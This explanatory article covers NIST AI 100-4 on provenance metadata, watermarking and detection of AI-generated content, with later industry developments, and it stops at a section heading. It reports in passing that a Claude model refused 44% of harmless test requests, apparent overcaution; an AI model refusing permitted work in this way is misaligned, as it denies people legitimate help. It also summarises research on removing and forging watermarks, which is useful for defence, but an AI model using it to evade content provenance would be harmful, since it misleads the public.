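# NIST AI 100-4: the US government's report on provenance, watermarking and detection of synthetic content

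## How the report came to be written, October 2023 to November 2024

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), catalogued as NIST AI 100-4, surveys technical methods for recording where digital content came from, marking and detecting AI-generated content, and keeping AI systems from producing sexual abuse imagery. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It is not a regulator, and companies generally follow its guidance by choice, but the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* that such guidance can set industry-wide expectations that end up in contracts.

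The agency also housed the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up to advance the science of AI safety. Synthetic content was one of the institute's priorities, according to NIST's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*. The institute released the final version of AI 100-4 on 20 November 2024.

### One image, from creation to viewing

The report originated with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines synthetic content as images, video, audio, text and other information "significantly modified or generated by algorithms, including by AI". (NIST's version has "altered" instead of "modified", but the meaning is the same.) In practice, NIST focuses on content that an AI system has generated or changed in a way that affects how people interpret it.

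Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a flooded high street. NIST divides the life of such a picture into creation, publication and consumption. At creation, the company running the generator can record the picture's provenance, meaning its origin and the history of changes made to it. It can do this with a watermark, which is information embedded in the content itself. An overt watermark is visible, like the logo on a stock photograph, while a covert one consists of small changes to the pixels that only a detector can pick up. The company can also use metadata, descriptive information such as the name of the tool and the date, which is attached to the file or stored separately and linked to it. It can add a digital signature to the metadata, a cryptographic proof of who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. NIST calls documenting and accessing such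 information "digital content transparency".

The user then crops the picture and publishes it as a news photograph. The record may be lost at this point, because a platform can drop the metadata when it processes the upload. A well-made covert watermark is more likely to survive, so NIST suggests using metadata and watermarks together.

At consumption, someone sees the flood picture and decides whether to believe it. A fact-checker can look for the watermark or read whatever metadata remains. If neither turns up, the fact-checker can try content-based detection, which uses traces in the picture to judge whether an AI system made it and doesn't rely on any deliberate mark. Any of these checks can produce a false positive, which flags something it shouldn't, such as a genuine flood photograph, or a false negative, which lets the generated picture through. Most of the measures in AI 100-4 apply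 at creation or consumption. Comparatively few apply at publication, although in this example the harmless image became misleading when someone posted it as news.

### What section 4.5 required

Section 4.5 of the order is headed "Reducing the Risks Posed by Synthetic Content", which NIST reused as the report's title. The section sets out four steps in sequence, and the deadlines for two of them were counted from the completion of the previous step.

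Paragraph (a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days, until 26 June 2024, to send a report to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees management across the federal agencies, and to the president's national security adviser. The report had to identify existing standards, tools and practices, and the prospects for better ones, on six subjects:

- authenticating content and tracking its provenance
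- labelling synthetic content, for instance with watermarks
- detecting synthetic content
- preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of real people
- testing the software used for these purposes
- auditing and maintaining synthetic content

Under paragraph (b), Commerce and OMB then had 180 days to develop guidance on tools for authentication and detection, with periodic updates. Under paragraph (c), OMB had a further 180 days to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate the content they publish, to increase public confidence in official material. Under paragraph (d), the council in charge of federal procurement rules was to consider amending them accordingly. If every office had used all the time allowed, the guidance would have been due in late December 2024 and the instructions to agencies in June 2025,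 five months after the order was revoked.

AI 100-4 is best understood as the public counterpart of the report that paragraph (a) required, rather than as that report itself. It covers the same six subjects in nearly the same words, but the U.S. Department of Commerce's April 2024 press release, *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order*, described it as complementary to "a separate report" for the White House. NIST's web page on the assignment, *Synthetic Content* (2023), also said that the public draft would inform the Secretary's report.

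It is less clear whether AI 100-4 also counts as the guidance under paragraph (b). NIST called the final version its "first synthetic content guidance report" and published it within the window for that step, but its announcement did not link the report to paragraph (b). The report could at least have served as the basis for that guidance. Other bodies were responsible for the steps in (c) and (d), and AI 100-4 fulfils neither.

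### Eleven months of drafting

NIST (2023) opened the work on 21 December 2023 with a request for information, a formal call for evidence from the public. Its questions on synthetic content went somewhat beyond the order's list. They covered how well labels withstand manipulation, whether malicious actors can get around them, whether small organisations can afford them, and how the risks differ for models whose weights anyone can download. Answers were due by 2 February 2024. Business associations asked for at least 60 more days in a letter posted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. That would have moved the deadline into April, less than three months before the Secretary's report was due.

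NIST published the draft on 29 April 2024, along with three other drafts under the same order: a risk profile for generative AI, a guide to secure software development and a plan for work on international standards. Comments on all four closed on 2 June. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates the final versions of the other three to 26 July 2024. AI 100-4 took almost four months longer.

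AI 100-4 came out on the opening day of the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of nine countries and the European Union, in San Francisco. Synthetic content was one of three topics on the agenda, which may explain the timing. NIST's fact sheet for the meeting (2024) describes AI 100-4 as a set of "voluntary approaches" and announces more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on the risks of synthetic content.

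### What commenters asked for

NIST lists 48 submissions on the draft. The submitters included Adobe, Intel, the software industry's trade association BSA, record labels, child-safety groups and several individuals. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains an open specification for signed provenance metadata, also commented.

Two privacy organisations focused on what a provenance record might reveal about the person who made the content. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, pointed out that metadata can show when and where someone created a file, which might be an immigration application or a medical scan. It also noted that people strip metadata to protect themselves, but the system only works if they leave it in place, a conflict that is hard to solve technically. The group wanted NIST to address biometric data, such as face prints, that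 could end up in these records. It also wanted NIST to study the risks to human rights, and cited a finding by the human rights organisation WITNESS that governments could use C2PA's system to require that journalists be identified. Finally, it urged NIST not to build on informal standards drafted mainly by the companies that would have to meet them.

The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) was less worried about provenance tracking. It accepted that a record can expose personal information to people who were never meant to have it, but argued that tracking can also protect privacy, for example by helping to enforce limits on how others use the data. It mainly wanted NIST to coordinate with the Federal Trade Commission, which was proposing a rule against impersonating individuals, and the Treasury, which had reported on AI-related fraud in finance, so that agencies did not issue conflicting advice.

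Coordination was also the first concern in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024), but the civil liberties group wanted it to include more parties. It thought the draft covered each technique thoroughly but didn't examine in enough depth what would happen when AI developers, social networks, search engines and app stores used them all at once. It warned that error rates could rise sharply, with authentic content wrongly labelled and synthetic content left unlabelled. It asked NIST to recommend a standing process to bring these parties together with users and civil society. It also counted at least eight calls for further research in the draft and asked NIST to name the companies that should give independent researchers the data to do it.

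Its most specific request was that NIST treat CSAM and NCII separately. A filter can reasonably aim to remove all sexual images of children, but it is usually impossible to tell from an intimate picture whether the adult in it consented. A similar filter for NCII would therefore probably suppress lawful material, including medical and educational images.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies, universities and media organisations, was mostly concerned with the audience. The draft distinguished direct disclosure, which a viewer can see, from indirect disclosure, which only a machine can read. The Partnership used the same terms in its own work and wanted NIST to apply them throughout, arguing that hidden signals matter only if they affect what people are eventually shown. It also asked for a separate section on signed metadata, more on social effects, and research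 into how often forged provenance labels appear in real content.

### What changed between draft and final

NIST partly adopted the Partnership on AI's position on audience. The final version of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) has a new section, 3.3, on presenting provenance information to people, with case studies and examples of how users misread it. The draft's table of contents lists no equivalent. NIST describes the treatment as brief, but it is broadly what the Partnership had in mind, though other commenters may have made the same point. On terminology, NIST moved away from what the Partnership wanted. The draft's main technical chapter opens with direct and indirect disclosure, while the final version of that chapter opens by dividing the tracking of provenance data from the detection of synthetic content, and sorts watermarks into overt and covert.

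NIST adopted less of what the Center for Democracy & Technology asked for. The chapter on abuse imagery still pairs CSAM with NCII in its title and in the subheadings on hashing, provenance tracking and red-teaming. NIST accepted the center's point about coordination, adding that many techniques work better when adoption is "widespread and coordinated", but did not suggest who should coordinate it. The World Privacy Forum's request about biometrics concerned face prints stored in metadata. The report now discusses biometrics among the harms, but as security systems that a synthetic face or voice might fool.

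Some of the cuts did not respond to any of these four groups. The draft listed "asserting ownership of content" among the purposes of transparency, and copyright among the harms. NIST removed both from the corresponding passages of the final version, although three music industry associations had filed a joint comment. It also removed a passage on how synthetic content disproportionately harms people who already face discrimination because of their gender or race.

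### Scope and overall judgement

AI 100-4 covers images, video, audio and text. It generally leaves out education, regulation and market incentives, though NIST accepts that technical methods may need such support because these methods affect society only through the people and organisations that adopt them. This partly explains how NIST treated the comments, since much of what the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted concerned institutions, and NIST had limited the report to techniques. The report mentions many commercial tools, but NIST states that it does not endorse them.

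The report's central judgement was already in the April draft and did not change after the comments: "None of these techniques offer comprehensive solutions on their own." Each technique's value depends on who uses it and for what. Provenance records may help a broad public, while content-based detectors may suit trained analysts better. For elections, defence or abuse investigations, NIST suggests layering several methods so that one can catch what another misses. NIST was more guarded in the final version about how ready the techniques are, adding a warning to the summary that the efficacy of many is not yet fully examined and that most may be years away from widespread use on mobile devices.

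NIST also says that transparency can make content more trustworthy but does not guarantee it, and can sometimes have the opposite effect. A real photograph of a flood, with an intact signature and accurate metadata, would pass every check described above. Someone could still post it years later as a picture of today's weather in another city, and a viewer who saw that it had passed might be more inclined to believe the caption.

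## Watermarks and metadata: the 2024 findings and what has happened since

A watermark is more likely than metadata to survive when a file is shared, but it holds very little information, while metadata can hold the file's full history. Section 3.1 of AI 100-4 examines both, and much of what companies have built since 2024 uses one to make up for the other's limitations.

### How a covert watermark works

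A covert watermark changes some property of the content according to a rule, and a detector recognises the change. In the picture of the flooded high street, the rule could be to replace the last binary digit of certain pixels' colour values with the digits of a message, which would have almost no visible effect. Such a mark is easy to make, but compressing or resizing the picture can destroy it. NIST describes sturdier methods that spread the signal through the whole picture or build it in during generation. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark for images, audio and video, uses a machine-learning system trained to make the changes and a matching detector trained to recognise them.

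Text is harder to watermark because it has less room for a watermark, small changes are more noticeable and anyone can edit it. The usual approach relies on the fact that language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, selecting each from a range of more or less likely candidates.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* describes a well-known version, the red/green watermark. Before each choice, the software uses the last few tokens to seed a random number generator, which puts part of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red one. It then adjusts the model's scores so that it picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. The lists change from one position to the next, so a reader sees no pattern. A detector can rebuild them without access to the model, count the green tokens and, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks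 for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, calculate a score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number that are green, and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. The score is how many standard deviations G is above the number expected by chance. The examples below assume that half the vocabulary is green, so γ is 0.5.

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | Green share | z |
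|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked, unedited | 200 | 140 | 70% | 5.7 |
| The same text after paraphrasing | 200 | 112 | 56% | 1.7 |
| Watermarked, unedited, but short | 20 | 14 | 70% | 1.8 |

Unmarked text would score 5.7 or more about once in a hundred million times, so that score is strong evidence that the unedited long text is watermarked. Unmarked text would reach each of the other two scores roughly one time in twenty. The short text has as strong a watermark as the long one, but 20 tokens are too few to rule out chance. For a given share of green tokens, the score grows with the square root of the text's length. At 56% green, the paraphrased text would have to be about 2,200 tokens long to score 5.7.

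Longer text does not make a watermark easier to detect if the model has no real choice of words. After "1 + 1 =", for example, only one token makes sense, and a watermark that changed it would make the answer wrong.

### Capacity, distortion and who holds the key

NIST compares a watermark to a communication channel with limited capacity. A developer can use that capacity to carry more information, or to repeat the same information so that it survives damage. Changing the content more heavily increases the capacity but makes the changes easier to notice. Most text watermarks carry no information beyond their presence. The image version of SynthID that Google DeepMind described in an October 2025 paper carries 136 bits. That is enough for an identifier pointing to a fuller record elsewhere, but not for a typical digital signature, which takes several hundred bits.

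Developers also have to decide who can run the detector. If they publish everything needed for detection, anyone can build a checking tool. But forgers can use that information to imitate the mark, and others can keep adjusting an image until the detector misses it. If developers keep the detection key private, users must trust whoever holds it and may need a different service for every AI company. NIST's topics for future research include a watermark that scales like a public one and is as secure as a private one.

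### Removal and forgery

Researchers have found most current watermarks vulnerable to removal. According to NIST, repeated paraphrasing can reduce detection to 20% for texts of about 225 words. In practical settings, paraphrasing made detection much less accurate for short texts but only slightly less accurate for those over about 400 words, which is consistent with the formula above. There was less research on audio and video, and the early results for audio were mixed.

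Mathematical proofs also show that watermarks can always be defeated, but only under certain assumptions. The proof for images covers only watermarks that keep the marked picture close, pixel by pixel, to an unmarked original. It doesn't cover some methods that build the mark in during generation, though researchers have removed at least one of those in experiments. The proofs for text differ in what they count as removal, how far they let the user constrain the model's output, and what they assume about the attacker's computing power and ability to change the wording without making it worse. A text watermark could therefore still be secure against people who lack the abilities that a proof assumes. NIST left open how much the effort of removing a watermark would deter malicious users.

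A more encouraging proof shows that a detector's ability to classify a source improves exponentially with the number of independent text samples, even if paraphrasing has almost erased the signs of AI in each one. An account that posts hundreds of generated messages should therefore be easier to identify than one that posts a single message.

Watermarks can also be forged, or spoofed, which can make a company appear responsible for something its model never produced. In one set of experiments that NIST cites, detectors classified forged text as another model's output 80% of the time. For images, spoofing reduced detectors' performance by around 5–20%, depending on the watermark. Robustness can make the problem worse for text, because a robust watermark survives small edits. If someone inserts a few toxic words into a model's answer, the whole passage will still be attributed to the model.

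Finally, some content is never watermarked. Watermarking software is usually separate from the model, so people who run a downloaded model on their own machines can leave it out.

### What a signature proves

Metadata on its own is easy to falsify, which is why provenance systems sign it. If the company behind the image generator signs the record for the flood picture, the process is roughly as follows:

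1. The company's software computes a hash, a short string derived from the picture and its metadata. Changing either one produces a different hash.
2. The software signs the hash with a private key that only the company should have.
3. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside body called a certificate authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to the company.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the public key and looks for the certificate authority on a trust list.

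If everything matches, the viewer knows who vouched for the record, but not whether the record is true. NIST compares the signature to notarisation because it shows only that the signer attested to the metadata. Believing the metadata still depends on trusting the signer to have checked it. Even an honest signer can leave something out, as when a camera signs a photograph as its own without recording that built-in AI altered it.

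C2PA's specification combines these steps with a record of edits and of the files used to make the content. When AI 100-4 came out, the coalition was still assembling its default trust list, and the main evaluation of the system was the coalition's own study of potential harms. NIST called for independent testing, noting that some outside experts had raised concerns about the system's security and complexity.

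A camera often works offline, so the manufacturer has to store a signing key inside it, where a thief might extract it. Attackers also occasionally compromise certificate authorities, which can let them obtain valid certificates under a false identity. Websites face the same risk, but it is harder to handle for media because a photograph may circulate for decades. If a certificate expires or its issuer revokes it, software needs a rule for handling the pictures that already carry it.

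A more common problem is that the record goes missing. Platforms often strip it to protect privacy, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. One remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an external repository and retrieve it using either an identifier in a watermark or a perceptual hash, which stays similar when someone crops or compresses the picture. Such repositories were not widespread in 2024. These methods help little with ordinary text, which generally loses its metadata when someone copies it into another document.

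### What the record reveals about people

The features that make provenance data useful can also make it intrusive. C2PA recommends that tools record information only if the user opts in, but it can't enforce this, and a careless or dishonest developer could build a tool that exposes a person's name or location without consent. If a file's metadata points to a web address, whoever runs that address can also see who looks it up when checking the file. NIST is particularly concerned about covert watermarks that carry personal data, because they are designed to be hard to remove and the people they identify may not know they are there.

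AI companies have avoided much of this privacy risk by recording very little. OpenAI says its marks contain no details of the user, organisation or prompt, and Anthropic says the same of users and organisations. This doesn't resolve WITNESS's concern that governments could use C2PA's system to identify journalists, because a record attached to a news photograph is most convincing when it shows who took it, where and when, while a mark on an AI-generated picture only has to name the tool.

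### Images and audio: one detector for several companies

OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to its images in 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks as a backup, acknowledging in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that metadata can be lost. NIST had suggested combining metadata and watermarks in this way. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July.

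OpenAI also introduced a public tool for checking whether an image came from its products. The Next Web, a technology news site, objected in *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* that the tool would do nothing about images from less scrupulous sources. The tool also covered only one company's output, an example of the inconvenience that NIST had predicted.

Google has since reduced that inconvenience by opening its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026. Only selected testers had access for more than a year before that, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao among the partners whose content the detector recognises, with Apple to follow. Google says more than 180 billion items carry the watermark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion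 images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The detector is not the public watermark described above, because people can submit files without getting the means to build their own detector. But it shows that several companies can share one private scheme, which solves much of the problem of scale if users are willing to rely on Google.

Simons writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. The forgery results are a reason to be more cautious, although they do not concern SynthID specifically. Another reason is that Google and OpenAI also mark files that their tools have only edited. Finding no mark is much weaker evidence that AI wasn't used, because the picture may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, or someone may have degraded the mark. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, notes that people have already made tools that they say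 can remove it.

### Text watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT

Companies had little commercial reason to watermark text in 2024. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, cited a survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. He concluded that watermarking put a company at a disadvantage and would not work anyway, because a determined cheat could switch to another model. An EU requirement to mark AI-generated text has since reduced that disadvantage, because it applies to rivals too. Anthropic began marking text from Claude models launched from August 2026 and has been adding older models. OpenAI announced in October that it would mark ChatGPT's text in the EU.

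Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text changes how the model makes its random choice, rather than raising the scores of certain words as a red/green watermark does. It draws many candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1, and a 1 beats a 0. A detector with the key recalculates these numbers for the finished text. They average about one half in unmarked text and more in marked text.

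NIST warned that some text watermarks might make the writing worse, but this now looks like a minor problem. Anthropic reports no effect in its internal tests. It also cites an experiment in which Google watermarked some of its Gemini chatbot's answers and found no statistically significant change in users' ratings. OpenAI also found no measurable loss of quality with its own method, textGrain.

Detection is much less impressive. OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a setting meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection falls to 17% when a quarter of the words are changed. OpenAI also tested the EU's 24 official languages at the same 1% setting and found rates from 42% for Romanian to 69% for Spanish. It later strengthened the watermark for the languages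 with lower rates.

Suppose a university checked 1,000 answers of about 200 tokens each, of which ChatGPT had written 100. If the students left the text alone, the detector would catch about 80 of those and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900. If they changed a quarter of the words, it would catch 17 and still wrongly flag 9, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations", and the company offers its detector only to approved research and similar institutions.

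Anthropic has disclosed less. The Next Web (2026) criticised it for publishing no false positive or false negative rates, without which a teacher or editor can't tell how much weight to give a result. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives none either, but it says regulators, fact-checkers, educational organisations and some others can apply to use the detector. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove the mark completely. OpenAI's figures are for a different method, but they suggest that a mark can partly survive and still be too weak to detect.

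The Next Web also objected that the watermark catches honest users and misses those who set out to avoid it. This is largely true, since Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the mark. The watermark is therefore better suited to identifying text that nobody has tried to disguise than to exposing a disinformation campaign. Honest users can also be misjudged even when the detector is correct. If a student writes an essay and Claude translates it, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every word of it. A teacher who saw the detector's result might conclude that the student had not written the essay.

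Outsiders have struggled to confirm that the watermark is even there. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find it in Claude Fable 5.1 without the key. A published test found nothing in ten initial configurations. Desyatirikov then had the model write a 40-digit number and pick one of four fruits, reasoning that a watermark would make the choice depend on the digits just before it. How often the model picked its most common choice varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusal rate differed across digits, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unmarked model from another developer also varied, by 59 points.

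The most persuasive evidence came in November, when Anthropic listed the two comparison models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as marked. Sonnet 5's variation on identical prompts rose from 12 to 47 points, with much the same pattern as Fable's. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect. Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most likely explanation for Fable's behaviour, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm that a particular response carries one.

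### Have these techniques reached phones?

NIST was too cautious about AI-generated content when it said that most approaches might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. People can now use ChatGPT's phone app to generate an image that carries both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. They can check a suspicious picture by uploading it to the Gemini app, a feature Google announced in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Neither step requires much computing on the phone, because the companies can do the marking and checking on their own servers.

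Photographs taken with the phone's own camera are harder to sign. To sign one at the moment of capture, the phone has to protect a private key from theft and record the time reliably, even without a connection. NIST listed both among the problems that still needed work in 2024. In the flood example, a genuine photograph has no AI watermark, so a signature from the camera would be one of the few positive signs that it is real.

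## Detectors, labels and abuse imagery: the 2024 findings and what has happened since

If the flood picture reaches a fact-checker without a signature or a watermark, the only technical evidence left is the picture itself. Section 3.2 of AI 100-4 covers content-based detectors, which examine that evidence. Since 2024, these detectors have performed poorly on images from new generators and had mixed results on text.

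### What detectors examine

Some of the evidence is visible or audible. NIST lists shadows that don't match the lighting, reflections that differ between a person's eyes, mismatched earrings, odd blinking, and speech that doesn't match the lip movements. A synthetic voice may lack the pauses and breaths of a real speaker. These mistakes are easy to show to an editor, but they are becoming rarer as generators improve.

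Other evidence is statistical. Software can separate a picture into coarse patterns, such as a gradually darkening sky, and fine ones, such as the texture of brick, and measure the strength of each. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports that older image generators left regular patterns when they enlarged a picture, and that early detectors relied on these. Tiny differences between the pixels of a camera's sensor add the same faint noise to every photograph it takes, so finding that noise is evidence that a picture is real. Some AI models leave a comparable fingerprint. Uneven compression can be a sign that someone altered part of a genuine picture.

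Text detectors often measure perplexity, which is how unlikely the words are according to a language model. Models tend to produce likely words, so their text often has lower perplexity than a person's. An unusual or elaborate prompt can reduce this difference. Some methods also need the probability that the model that generated the text gave to each word. If that model is unknown, the detector has to use a similar one.

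Some detectors apply a fixed formula to such measurements, while others learn from labelled examples of real and synthetic content. Detectors usually produce a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the cutoff above which the detector flags content.

A detector trained on one generator's pictures learns that generator's traces, and a newer generator may leave fainter or different ones. Compressing or resizing a picture weakens these traces further. NIST considers tests on generators the detector wasn't trained on both harder and more realistic, because fact-checkers often don't know which generator to suspect.

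### The figures NIST had in 2024

NIST reports detector performance as accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of items that a detector classifies correctly at a chosen cutoff. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so it doesn't depend on any one cutoff. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a detector that scores every synthetic item above every real one has an AUC of 100%.

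| What the studies tested | Results that NIST cited |
|---|---|
| Images from unfamiliar generators | Accuracy of 61–70% in one study and 50–62% in another |
| Video | Accuracy of 62–99% |
| Audio | Accuracy from 50% to well above 90% |
| Text of about 750 words | AUC of about 90%; for the best detectors, about 80% or more after paraphrasing |
| Short text | Little better than chance |
| People judging text | 61–100% correct in one study, no better than chance in another |
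| People judging images, audio and video | Near chance |

These results come from different studies with different test material, so they don't show that synthetic video is easier to detect than synthetic images. The highest figures also don't reliably predict how well a detector will work on a clip from an unknown source. Most audio research, for example, covered synthetic English speech, and background noise or a second speaker can make detection worse. The people who scored up to 100% were experienced chatbot users judging answers to questions, and their accuracy varied with the language and subject.

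### Newer tests of image detectors

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, tested image detectors on 253,200 pictures, half of them real and half from 26 generators dating from 2025 and 2026. They first ran 15 detectors as the developers had released them. Most were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and the best reached 55%. Three caught at most 0.2% of the generated pictures because they classified almost everything as real. The 15 included FreqNet (55% accuracy), CNNDet (53%) and Gram-Net (52%), which NIST had used as examples of detection tools.

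CNNDet, a detector from 2020, became much more accurate, reaching 85%, after Ding and colleagues retrained it on about 12,700 newer pictures from their collection. Their own detector did best, at 88.5%, but its accuracy fell to 70% and 68% on two other collections, which included pictures from generators absent from its training data.

Those last two figures are close to the top of the range NIST gave for unfamiliar generators in 2024. The tests differ too much to rule out progress, and commercial services that retrain often may do better than these research models. Still, a newsroom would be unwise to rely on one of these detectors for a picture of unknown origin. The best one was 88.5% accurate but wrongly flagged about 10% of real pictures. If a newsroom used it to check 1,000 pictures, 50 of them AI-generated, it would catch about 44 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 98 real ones.

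NIST advised evaluators to test detectors on content from generators that the detectors weren't trained on, and on files with the kinds of damage that are common online. Gushchin and colleagues did both in a 2026 competition with 42 generators. They gave teams training images from 20 of them and held back most of the strongest generators for later stages. They also distorted half of the test images with up to five successive changes, such as blur, noise and compression.

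Some of the 20 teams that finished relied on very large models. Ant International's entry combined two, with 14 billion parameters in total, and processed about 2.2 pictures a second on a data-centre chip. That rate, about 190,000 pictures a day, is plenty for a fact-checker, but a large social network would need a great many chips to check every upload.

### Newer tests of audio and text detectors

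For audio, *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) describes a blind test with 21,000 samples, including synthetic speech from 17 text-to-speech models. The test had three tasks of increasing difficulty: detecting unaltered synthetic speech, speech that had been compressed or similarly processed, and speech altered to avoid detection. Separate tasks are useful because a single accuracy figure would hide cases where a detector does well on clean recordings but fails on a compressed voice message.

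NIST ran its own test of text detection in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025), which asked 11 teams to tell human summaries of articles from AI-generated ones. The first round used 104 summaries, 40 written by people and the rest by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The teams' 50 submissions had AUCs ranging from about 40%, which is worse than guessing, to 100%. In later rounds, other teams supplied summaries meant to pass as human. Some of these fooled most detectors, but a few detectors recognised the output of most generators.

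AUCs generally rose over the three rounds, which Iyer and colleagues took as a sign that the detectors had improved. That is plausible, but the test material changed each time, and part of the rise may reflect which teams dropped out, since only six of the 11 took part in the third round. The study also covered only summaries written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, whereas much real writing is a mixture. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old models now, so the results may not apply to current ones.

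NIST has been slower to test other media. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Discriminators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) set out how the agency would test image detectors. In late October 2026, NIST's programme page still listed image and audio challenges as upcoming and gave results only for the text pilot. A new text challenge and one on image watermarks were under way. The page listed no video challenge.

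### Why false positives matter so much

Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 50 of the essays, the detector correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 950, so about one flag in five is a mistake. If AI wrote only 10, the detector correctly flags 8 and still wrongly flags about 10, so more than half of the flagged students are innocent even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

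NIST notes that universities have wrongly accused students of cheating because of such detectors, and that detectors wrongly flag English text more often when the writer is not a native speaker. A low overall error rate can hide this difference. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of 100 honest students who are non-native speakers and 0.5% of 850 who are native speakers, its overall error rate would still be about 1%. But roughly half of the students wrongly flagged would be non-native speakers, who make up little more than a tenth of the honest students.

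Accuracy and AUC can also be misleading here because they combine both kinds of error in one figure. Imagine two detectors:

- Detector A gives 80% of AI essays a higher score than any human essay, but can't tell the other 20% from human work.
- Detector B gives 80% of human essays a lower score than any AI essay, but can't tell the other 20% from AI work.

Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 90%. If a university sets each detector's cutoff so that it wrongly flags 1% of human essays, A catches about 80% of the AI essays. B catches only about 5%, because it scores many human essays as highly as the AI ones.

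For this reason, some of the experts NIST cites prefer to report the share of synthetic content a detector catches when the cutoff holds false positives to a fixed low rate, such as 0.01%. NIST presents this as their view and doesn't set a standard of its own. It says that whether catching 80% at a 1% false positive rate would be good enough depends on what happens to the people the detector flags.

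In NIST's text pilot, Iyer and colleagues reported the catch rate at a much looser limit, a false positive rate of 10%, which would mean 95 wrong flags among the university's 950 human essays. That may be acceptable for comparing research systems, but not for disciplining students. Iyer and colleagues also warned against treating a detector's score as a probability. For example, a detector that gave every human essay 0.90 and every AI essay 0.95 would have a perfect AUC, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it would flag every essay.

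### What labels do to trust

A fact-checker can weigh a detector's score against other evidence, but most readers will see only a label, such as an icon on a picture, a notice before a video or a note beside a post. NIST found little agreement on how to design these labels or how well they work.

The most worrying result the report cites is that provenance labels can reduce trust in honest content. In one study, showing people where media came from lowered their trust in manipulated items, as intended. But they did not separate the reliability of the record from that of the content. When a label described the record as incomplete or falsified, they trusted even honest content less than if they had seen no record. A newspaper's genuine flood photograph could therefore look fake because an editing program had damaged its metadata. NIST concludes that if this effect is widespread, showing flawed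 provenance information could be worse than showing none. The problem could become more common as more companies attach records and more people come across broken ones.

Too much detail confuses people, and too little doesn't help them interpret what they see. Some early research found that people paid less attention to a post's format or a misinformation label than to the story in the post.

Labels can also either describe how someone made the content, as "AI-generated" does, or warn about its effect, as "deceptive" does. The BBC, for example, used AI to replace the faces of interviewees who needed anonymity, and told viewers so through narration and captions. Those interviews were AI-altered but not deceptive. NIST took this example from case studies in which organisations described their own work, so it doesn't show how viewers reacted.

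NIST has since begun to study more directly whether readers believe what they read. In its 2026 text challenge, NIST asks teams to build detectors that judge whether AI wrote a text and estimate what proportion of readers will believe its main message. Readers may believe an AI-generated falsehood and reject one written by a person, so identifying who wrote a text isn't enough to predict whether they will believe it.

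### Why provenance marks do little for victims of abuse imagery

NIST found little evidence that provenance labels reduce the harm from AI-generated child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Labels are meant to prevent deception, but a fabricated sexual image can humiliate the person it depicts even if every viewer knows that AI made it. Many people who make this material also use freely available models, from which they can remove safeguards.

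Marks might still help investigators tell synthetic images from photographs of children who need rescuing, but a false mark could lead them to overlook a real victim. Section 5 of AI 100-4 therefore deals mainly with ways to stop AI systems from producing the images and to limit their spread.

### Filtering training data, prompts and outputs

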